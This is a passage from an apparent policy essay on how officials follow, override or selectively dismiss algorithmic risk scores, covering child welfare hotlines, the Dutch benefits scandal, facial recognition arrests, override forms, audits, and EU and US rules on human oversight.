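Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards more scrutiny. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and began to worry about cuts that might not have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 in a case of alleged sexual abuse led staff to alert colleagues who were already looking into the family.

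The researchers also found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions, and took this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed them. But the result is surprising, because even caseworkers who never looked at a score would tend to investigate families with high ones if they noticed the same dangers that raised the scores. The lack of a clear link suggests that the caseworkers' judgments and the scores reflected rather different things, or that 207 reports were too few to reveal a link. Within the margin of error, the odds of an investigation could be about 80% higher at a score of 15 than at a score of 5.

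The transcripts also don't show who was right. One team dismissed a score of 19 in a case of suspected neglect, partly because the boy "eventually made it home from school that day." The caseworkers may have understood things about the family that the score didn't reflect, or they may have talked themselves out of heeding a warning. They also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new, so later teams may have treated it differently.

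### When the score itself is wrong

The strongest case for discretion comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers at a child welfare hotline use a similar score to decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, which let researchers identify errors without waiting years to see what happened to each child. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) analysed decisions made with these scores and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some high scores required a supervisor's approval.

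Workers may have overridden some faulty scores without looking at them. Suppose the screen displays a 17 when the correct score is 5. A worker who never looks at the screen will probably see little danger in the family's file and decide not to investigate. The records will show that she overrode a faulty score, though she never saw it. Workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it completely. But the evidence that independent judgment limited the damage is stronger than the evidence that workers could recognise a bad score.

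A "wrong" score here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have calculated. Even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to a particular child. Workers had access to many of the same records as the model, so they had a fair chance of sensing that a score didn't fit. They would find it harder to catch a mistake that the model had learned from those records.

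Allegheny's workers also seem to have reduced racial gaps in investigation rates. In a 2022 paper, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analyzed four years of decisions and interviewed workers. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, it would have investigated Black children's cases at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children's, compared with 9 points when workers decided. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses. The researchers later repeated the analysis with updated county data and reached the same main conclusion.

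This is nearly the opposite of selective adherence. But the comparison is with a hypothetical county where the algorithm alone made the decisions, which nobody had proposed, so it doesn't show that the tool made workers fairer than before. A smaller gap also isn't necessarily better for children, since some children whose cases workers chose not to investigate may have been in danger.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced workers at a child abuse hotline followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely to order an investigation at the same score. The difference between senior and newer workers did not vary by the child's race. In an agency with high turnover, decisions could therefore move closer to the scores as new staff replace those who learned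 the job without the tool, even if no individual worker changes how they use it.

Broader evidence on child welfare is encouraging but mixed. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with hundreds of social workers, found that human oversight of an algorithm can make decisions both more efficient and more equitable. Grimon and Mills point out that workers may know things an algorithm doesn't and may care about more than accuracy. Eiermann (2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 American counties and found that agencies that adopted predictive tools confirmed fewer cases of maltreatment among Black and Hispanic children but more among poor and high-risk children. The tools didn't reduce later confirmed maltreatment, and their effects varied between counties.

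### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Allegheny's workers apparently reduced a model's disparities. The Dutch tax authorities also had a discriminatory model, but their officials' checks did not protect against it. In the Dutch scandal, the authorities wrongly suspected parents of cheating on childcare benefits. They could demand the whole benefit back over a small mistake on a form, so a false suspicion could ruin a family.

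The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office had discriminated in its use of nationality. The office's risk model used whether an applicant was Dutch as one of its indicators, and officials had also used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system didn't show them why an application had scored highly, so they couldn't see when nationality had contributed to the score.

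Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence, and it fits, since a high score for a foreign parent would have matched what some officials already suspected. But the outcome would have looked much the same if officials had accepted every flag, because the model was already flagging too many foreign parents. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how often staff cleared Dutch and foreign applicants with the same score. We can't work that out from the finding that both the model and the officials' searches used nationality.

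It does show why a human reviewer may fail to catch discrimination. The official can suspect the same people the model flags, perhaps because the same managers chose the criteria for both.

### Police who ignore maps and accept faces

Field research suggests that police officers often resist tools that direct their daily work. Eiermann and colleagues, citing work by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin on police and courts, describe resistance that ranges from foot-dragging to open attempts to discourage a tool's use. Officers and judges tend to resist when a tool threatens their expertise or autonomy. The Colorado caseworkers showed no such hostility, perhaps because they had less status to defend.

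How a police force is organised also affects whether officers follow predictions. Albert Meijer and colleagues compared predictive policing in Berlin and Amsterdam, and found that a system could constrain officers like a cage in one force and work more like a colleague in the other. An officer who ignores a map of predicted burglaries may distrust the model, or may just resent being told where to drive.

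Facial recognition has led to the opposite problem. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, which he hadn't done. A search had matched a blurry image from a security video to his old driving licence photograph. A detective put that photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but hadn't seen the theft in person. She picked Williams, and police held him for about thirty hours.

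This looks like automation bias, but the line-up may have made the case seem stronger than it was. A search through a huge collection of photographs finds people who resemble the suspect, so someone comparing those photographs with the same video may well see a resemblance too. The detective seemed to have two pieces of evidence, but the second depended almost entirely on the first.

Several other Americans have been wrongly arrested after similar matches. These cases show that human review can fail badly, but we can't tell how often it does, because we don't know how many searches police ran or how many false matches they rejected. Wrongful arrests become public when the victims sue, but matches that detectives sensibly discard go unreported.

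The contrast between predictive maps and facial recognition fits the experiments on people without a firm view. A patrol officer who has worked a district for ten years already has opinions about where burglars go, while a detective with a blurry video has no suspect until the software gives her one, and she bases the rest of her investigation on that match.

### Workload, blame and the freedom to disagree

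The settings differ in how long officials have and how easily they can say no.

| Setting | Conditions for the decision | Freedom to override | Response to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | One judge, a few minutes | Wide | More leniency at first, much of it temporary |
| Virginia sentencing | One judge with sentencing guidelines | Wide | Frequent overrides, especially of lenient recommendations |
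| Douglas County child welfare | A team, about 12 minutes a report, score seen last | Wide, though a supervisor may review the decision | Two decisions changed |
| Allegheny child welfare | A hotline worker with access to family records | Some overrides need a supervisor's approval | Less following of miscalculated scores |
| Detroit face match | A detective with no other suspect | Wide | An arrest after a weak check |

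Lack of time alone can't explain the pattern. Kentucky's judges decided within minutes and still rejected many recommendations, and the Detroit detective had time to investigate further.

Fear of blame explains more of officials' decisions. Judges became more lenient when a score or recommendation could protect them from criticism, and the Colorado teams changed their minds only when ignoring a high score might have left a child in danger. But officials aren't always cautious. In one court system, judges overrode 12% of recommendations for release and more than half of those for detention, roughly the opposite of what Virginia's judges did.

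Officials' freedom to override a tool depends on their position as well as on the rules. American immigration officers almost never overrode their tool's recommendation to detain someone, perhaps because they are less independent than judges. Albright cites research in which the immigration agency's release rate fell by half after the agency stopped the tool from recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

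## Feedback, procedures and rules that change the pattern

An official usually finds out only whether the model's predictions she acted on were right. She therefore never discovers many of the mistakes she makes by ignoring predictions, and can't learn from them.

Suppose a benefits investigator receives 100 fraud flags. Fifty match what she expects of the claimant and 50 don't, and 30% of each group are correct. She investigates 40 of the flags that match her expectations and 10 of the others.

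| | Flags she expected | Flags she didn't expect |
|---|---|---|
| Flags received | 50 | 50 |
| Flags she investigates | 40 | 10 |
| Investigations that find fraud | 12 | 3 |
| Investigations that find nothing | 28 | 7 |
| Frauds she never learns about | 3 | 12 |

Each kind of flag is right in 30% of her investigations. But she may mostly remember 12 successes of one kind and 3 of the other, which seems to justify her choices. In his review of confirmation bias, Nickerson describes this habit of looking mainly at positive cases.

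Even if she keeps a careful count, she learns little about the flags she rarely follows, because three frauds in ten investigations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If she tries three unexpected flags, there is a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that all three are wrong. She may then stop following such flags and never discover that she was unlucky. Three early failures among the flags she expected would do less damage, because she would probably keep investigating them.

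Her choices can also affect the model if the agency retrains it on her results. Suppose the agency counts every claimant she didn't investigate as honest. In the new data, 24% of the claims she expected to be fraudulent are marked as fraud, compared with 6% of the others, so a fair model would learn to rate the first group as four times as risky. Its predictions would then match hers more often, and she might take that as further evidence that she had been right. If the agency uses only the claims she investigated, the two rates are equal, but one of them is based on ten cases.

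### Finding out about the rejected predictions

The most direct remedy is to check some of the flags she rejected. If the agency picks 20 of her 40 rejected unexpected flags at random and investigates them, it should find about six frauds, which would show her that these flags are as good as the ones she follows. But it would also investigate about 14 honest people whom an official had decided not to investigate. Tax authorities accept a similar burden on honest people when they audit some returns at random. A court can't so easily release people at random to find out whether a judge was right to jail them.

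Some experimental evidence suggests that this kind of feedback would help. In Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, participants who were told the model's accuracy mostly stopped judging it by how often it agreed with them. But their score covered every case, whereas an official's own experience covers only the cases she chose to pursue.

An agency could give each official a similar score and a record of how often she was right when she disagreed with the model. This record would be most useful to an overconfident official, who may not know that the model is usually right when they disagree. It would take a long time to collect in child welfare, where the Colorado score predicted what would happen to a family over two years. Police could collect it faster, because a patrol officer could learn within hours which road the robbers took.

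### Deciding before the advice appears

Agencies can also have officials record their own decision before they see the prediction. This gives an official something to compare the prediction with, so she is less likely to adopt a wrong one by default. The agency also learns what she would have done without the model, so it can tell whether the prediction influenced her or she already agreed with it. Green and Chen found the smallest racial gap in the influence of risk scores when people made their own estimate first, although part of the improvement may have come from how they measured it.

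However, people may become attached to a judgment they record before seeing an algorithm's advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording a finding first didn't make them take longer.

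Asking officials for their own judgment before they see a prediction can reduce automation bias but make selective disregard worse. The Colorado caseworkers discussed each report before looking at the score, and then found reasons to dismiss scores that contradicted them. Whether an agency should ask for a first judgment depends on which error it has more reason to fear. A detective with a blurry video and no suspect might benefit from describing the thief's face before she sees the software's candidates. But a caseworker who already distrusts a family may wrongly dismiss a low score, and writing "investigate" first won't make her more open to it.

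An agency could ask a second official, who hasn't committed to either answer, to decide the cases where the first official and the model disagree. If they disagree in 30 of 100 cases, that adds 30 files to read. It would be better not to tell the second official which answer came from the model, because she may side with her colleague if she knows.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues more broadly that the quality of oversight depends on officials' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. She suspects that AI weakens relationships with colleagues, because a risk score looks certain and so gives professionals less reason to ask each other for advice. The radiologists' reluctance to seek a second opinion fits her concern, though in their case it came from committing to an answer. Talking to colleagues doesn't guarantee good oversight, since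 the Colorado caseworkers dismissed unwelcome scores as a team.

### Steps that force people to think

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick judgment so that people think more carefully. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants swapped ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to ask for the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to decide alone before seeing it.

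Participants who faced one of these steps accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they disliked the steps, and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The steps also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than they helped others, and those people may not be the ones an agency is most worried about.

These steps are meant for people who accept advice without thinking. An official who rejects unwelcome advice may already be thinking hard about what is wrong with it, and she needs to apply the same scrutiny to advice she likes. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tried to get people to do this, using the research on capital punishment that had divided students five years earlier. Asking people to be fair and unbiased made little difference. But the bias largely disappeared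 when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

A caseworker who objects that a low score ignores recent events could similarly ask herself whether she would have raised that objection if she had already decided not to investigate. The question takes a few seconds and is meant to counter the confirmation bias that Eiermann and colleagues observed in Colorado. But an official who has to answer it hundreds of times a month may soon do so without thinking.

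### When disagreeing takes more work

A step that slows people down also makes one choice easier than the other unless it applies equally to both. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of making it more work to disagree with an AI. They told 2,784 Americans recruited online that an AI had copied greenhouse gas emissions figures from company reports, and asked them to check the figures while the original table was visible on the same screen. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

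Half the participants only had to mark the AI's figures as correct or incorrect. The other half also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, while accepting a figure still took one click. The second group rejected fewer figures and missed more of the AI's errors.

They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy didn't fall. It was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The paper's abstract includes only the finding that people accepted more wrong suggestions, which makes the duty look more harmful than it was. Having to type in a figure may have worked partly as a check. Someone who thinks the AI is wrong has to find a better number in the table, and may discover in the process that the AI was right.

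A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did seeing three wrong figures or three right ones at the start. Perhaps people were already trying as hard as they could. They caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, and neither a bonus nor a pause to reflect provides that understanding.

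Participants' attitudes had a clearer effect. Those who had expressed a low opinion of AI a week earlier were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Beck and colleagues suggest measuring reviewers' attitudes when choosing them. But the AI got four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy wrong, so doubt was bound to be useful. With a model that is right in 95 cases out of 100, a sceptical reviewer would have many more chances to reject correct advice.

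Agencies more often ask for a written reason than for a corrected number. An official who can't think of a reason may reconsider, and the reasons officials give may reveal a fault in the model, such as its failure to account for roadworks. But if only overrides need a reason, following the model becomes the easier choice, especially for an official with only mild doubts.

Requiring a form for each override can widen the gap between how often an official follows predictions that fit her expectations and how often she follows those that don't. Suppose she overrides 10 of 50 flags that fit her expectations, mostly because of small doubts, and 20 of 50 that contradict them, mostly because she feels sure the flags are wrong. The agency then introduces a ten-minute form. She drops half of the first group of overrides but only a tenth of the second, which leaves 5 and 18, so the gap grows from 10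 overrides to 13.

| | Flags that fit her expectations | Flags that contradict them |
|---|---|---|
| Follows without the form | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Follows when each override needs the form | 45 of 50 (90%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |

She now follows the model in 77 cases out of 100 instead of 70, but the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 26, so the higher overall rate may not be an improvement. The form might have the opposite effect if her strong objections come from a prejudice she would be embarrassed to put in writing. An agency would have to try the form and look at the two kinds of flag separately to find out.

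### The Home Office's accept button

The UK Home Office appears to have made it more work for officials to reject an algorithm's recommendation than to accept it. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which immigration action officials should consider next. In November 2024, the Guardian reported on training manuals obtained by the campaign group Privacy International. According to the manuals, an official who rejected a recommendation about returning someone to their country of origin had to tick boxes and write an explanation. Accepting it required no explanation, only clicking a button and confirming that other systems were up to date. Privacy International feared that officials would rubber-stamp the recommendations.

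In a statement quoted by the ICO, the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, the Home Office described the process differently. It said that a staff member considers each recommendation and can accept or reject it, that there are no targets for either, and that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. Both descriptions can be true, because officials without targets still have a queue of cases, and rejecting a recommendation takes longer than accepting it.

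Neither description shows how much the form affects decisions. The Home Office could find out by dropping the form for a random group of staff and checking whether they reject more recommendations. The question is still current, because an October 2026 report for the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, includes IPIC among the tools that the immigration system is trialling or using (Chiusi, 2026, *Automated Discrimination*).

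One alternative is to ask officials for a short reason in a random tenth of cases, whether they accept or reject the prediction. This treats both choices alike and takes less time overall. But the reasons for accepting may not be very useful. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial justified their choices by repeating the AI agent's arguments, and few of them mentioned the agent.

### Knowing that someone will ask

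A written reason may matter more if the official knows that somebody will read it. Lerner and Tetlock's review of the psychology of accountability, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that accountability makes people think more openly only if they know, before they form a view, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose opinion they don't know. People who learn this afterwards tend to defend what they have already decided, and people who know the audience's opinion tend to adopt it.

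What people are accountable for also matters. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from over-relying on the aid. Accountability for other parts of the task didn't have this benefit.

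This evidence concerns deference, and selective adherence may respond differently. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out to test this in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* by repeating their Dutch school board experiment. They randomly assigned some participants to be accountable before they decided, expecting accountability to weaken the effect of the teacher's ethnic background. Their conference abstract states this as a hypothesis and reports no results.

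Such an experiment would need a large sample, because the original gap between the two names was less than four percentage points. Even if accountability removed that gap completely, researchers would need roughly 8,000 participants, about ten times as many as in the original comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A smaller experiment that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence that accountability does not work.

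Officials are often held accountable for outcomes rather than for how they reach decisions. A judge may be blamed for a bad release, but nobody will notice if someone she jailed would have stayed out of trouble. Asking her to answer for outcomes alone may push her to jail more people, or to follow whichever recommendation protects her from blame. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests asking her how she reached the decision instead. But if her court's leaders make it known that they want judges to follow the tool, she will also know which answer they prefer.

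### Auditing overrides by group

An audit can reveal a pattern that no single explanation would show. In a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul and colleagues recommended monitoring overrides. The EU's data protection supervisor lists auditing and sampling among the practical measures in the TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). These checks are meant both to find and to deter unequal treatment.

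Audits work better for whole agencies than for individual officials. In the benefits agency described earlier, officials sanctioned 60% of flagged claimants in group A and 80% in group B. For an official who handles 20 flags from each group, that means 12 sanctions in group A and 16 in group B. Even if every official were 70% likely to sanction any flagged claimant, whatever their group, roughly one in five would show a gap at least that large by chance. An agency that disciplined officials for such gaps would punish many who had treated both groups alike. With 500 flags from each group, chance would almost never produce a 20-point gap.

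An agency with too few real cases to compare can create test cases. It could give different officials the same file and the same score, and change only the claimant's name. Airport software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags to check whether screeners notice them. Because the files would otherwise be identical, real differences between claimants couldn't explain a gap in the officials' decisions. But officials would spend time on people who don't exist, and they might become more careful only with files that look like tests.

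An official who worries about her override rates can also satisfy an audit by following every prediction for every group. Her record will look even across groups, but she will pass on all of the model's mistakes, including any bias. An audit therefore has to check whether overrides were right as well as how they were distributed, which again raises the problem of learning about cases in which nobody acted.

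The agency also needs to know which group each person belongs to. Many people will be reluctant to tell it, particularly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities used people's nationality. One precaution is to keep the data with an auditor and away from caseworkers and the model.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In some of these cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police work.

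An agency can't escape Article 22 by having someone approve every output without checking it. European regulators' guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score when deciding whom to accept. Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the test is still whether a person was meaningfully involved.

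All of this addresses deference to the algorithm. An official who accepts some scores and rejects others is clearly making decisions, so Article 22 gives no protection against how she chooses which to reject. A high rate of overrides could help an agency show that its officials are meaningfully involved, even if most of those overrides spare members of a group the officials prefer.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, and interpret its output correctly. The provider must also enable them to keep in mind that people can come to rely on an output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act mentions systems that give information or recommendations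 to human decision-makers as a particular concern.

Article 14 warns about automation bias but doesn't mention the opposite tendency to dismiss an output because it is unwelcome. It also requires that the person overseeing the system be able to disregard or override the output, without addressing selective use of that power. The warning might even make selective use more likely. An official who has learned that people trust machines too much has a respectable reason to reject any score she dislikes, and may not think of the warning when a score agrees with her.

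The article could arguably be read more broadly. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which include equal treatment. If officials predictably use a fair score in a discriminatory way, a regulator could argue that the provider should have designed for it. The duty to help people interpret the output correctly might also cover cases where an official treats the same score as serious for one group and unreliable for another. It is hard to know whether a court would accept these arguments.

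In a legal article also called *Better Together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue that human oversight under the Act is meant to serve fairness, partly by countering illegal discrimination. They conclude that the Act only partly supports this aim and that it lacks, among other things, rules on how an organisation should arrange oversight and how long it should last. Their argument is mostly about people correcting an unfair machine, but addressing selective adherence requires a rule for people who introduce unfairness into a fair machine's results.

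TechDispatch lists "fitting intentions" among the qualities that people mistakenly assume human operators will have, and it recommends choosing operators who do have them. This would exclude an official who knowingly misuses a score, but it would do less about a well-meaning caseworker who doesn't notice that she looks harder for flaws in some scores than in others. Ordinary discrimination law applies to both, but a claimant would have difficulty proving discrimination because she sees only her own case, and the pattern is visible only in the agency's records.

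The AI Act's rules on oversight don't apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date, partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The annex uses include law enforcement, employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Until the rules apply, public bodies in the EU must rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

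### Human review as a reason for fewer safeguards

In the United States, human review has become an argument for applying fewer safeguards to a model. A government-wide policy from April 2025 requires federal agencies to assess how "high-impact" AI might affect people's rights, train the staff who use it, and give people a chance to appeal. A system counts as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety.

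The Department of Homeland Security has used this definition to exclude some of its immigration enforcement tools from the high-impact category. The policy presumes that several of them are high-impact, but the department says its staff don't fully rely on their outputs. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that people can't review an output independently once they have seen it. She is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that often opposes the Trump administration in court, but wrote in a personal capacity.

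Froude's best example is a surveillance tower on the border. Its software analyzes camera images, estimates whether a moving object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. The department argues that the tower only reports something it has been trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Her reply is convincing because an agent who learns about a person only from the tower has no earlier judgment to compare with the alert. The agent may decide on arrival that nothing is wrong, but the system has already determined whom agents confront and whom they leave alone.

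Froude's general claim is too strong. People can find an output hard to disregard, as participants did in the face-matching experiments. But scores rarely changed the Colorado caseworkers' decisions, and most participants in the Dutch school board experiments didn't follow the low score. An output can also influence a decision without being a principal basis for it.

The department's argument has a similar weakness, because the presence of a reviewer doesn't show that the reviewer decides independently. Both sides' claims could be tested against records. For a tool that suggests people to investigate, the department could have some agents assess a sample of cases without seeing the output and compare their decisions with those of agents who saw it. For the tower, it could count how many patrols begin without an alert. If almost none do, the alert is a principal basis for sending agents out,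 whatever they decide when they arrive.

The exemption also removes some safeguards that would make human review more reliable. Training could teach agents when a system tends to fail, and appeals would reveal some mistakes that agents would otherwise never hear about. Reclassifying the tools as high-impact would not guarantee training or appeals, because the policy lets an agency's chief AI officer waive the safeguards even for high-impact systems.
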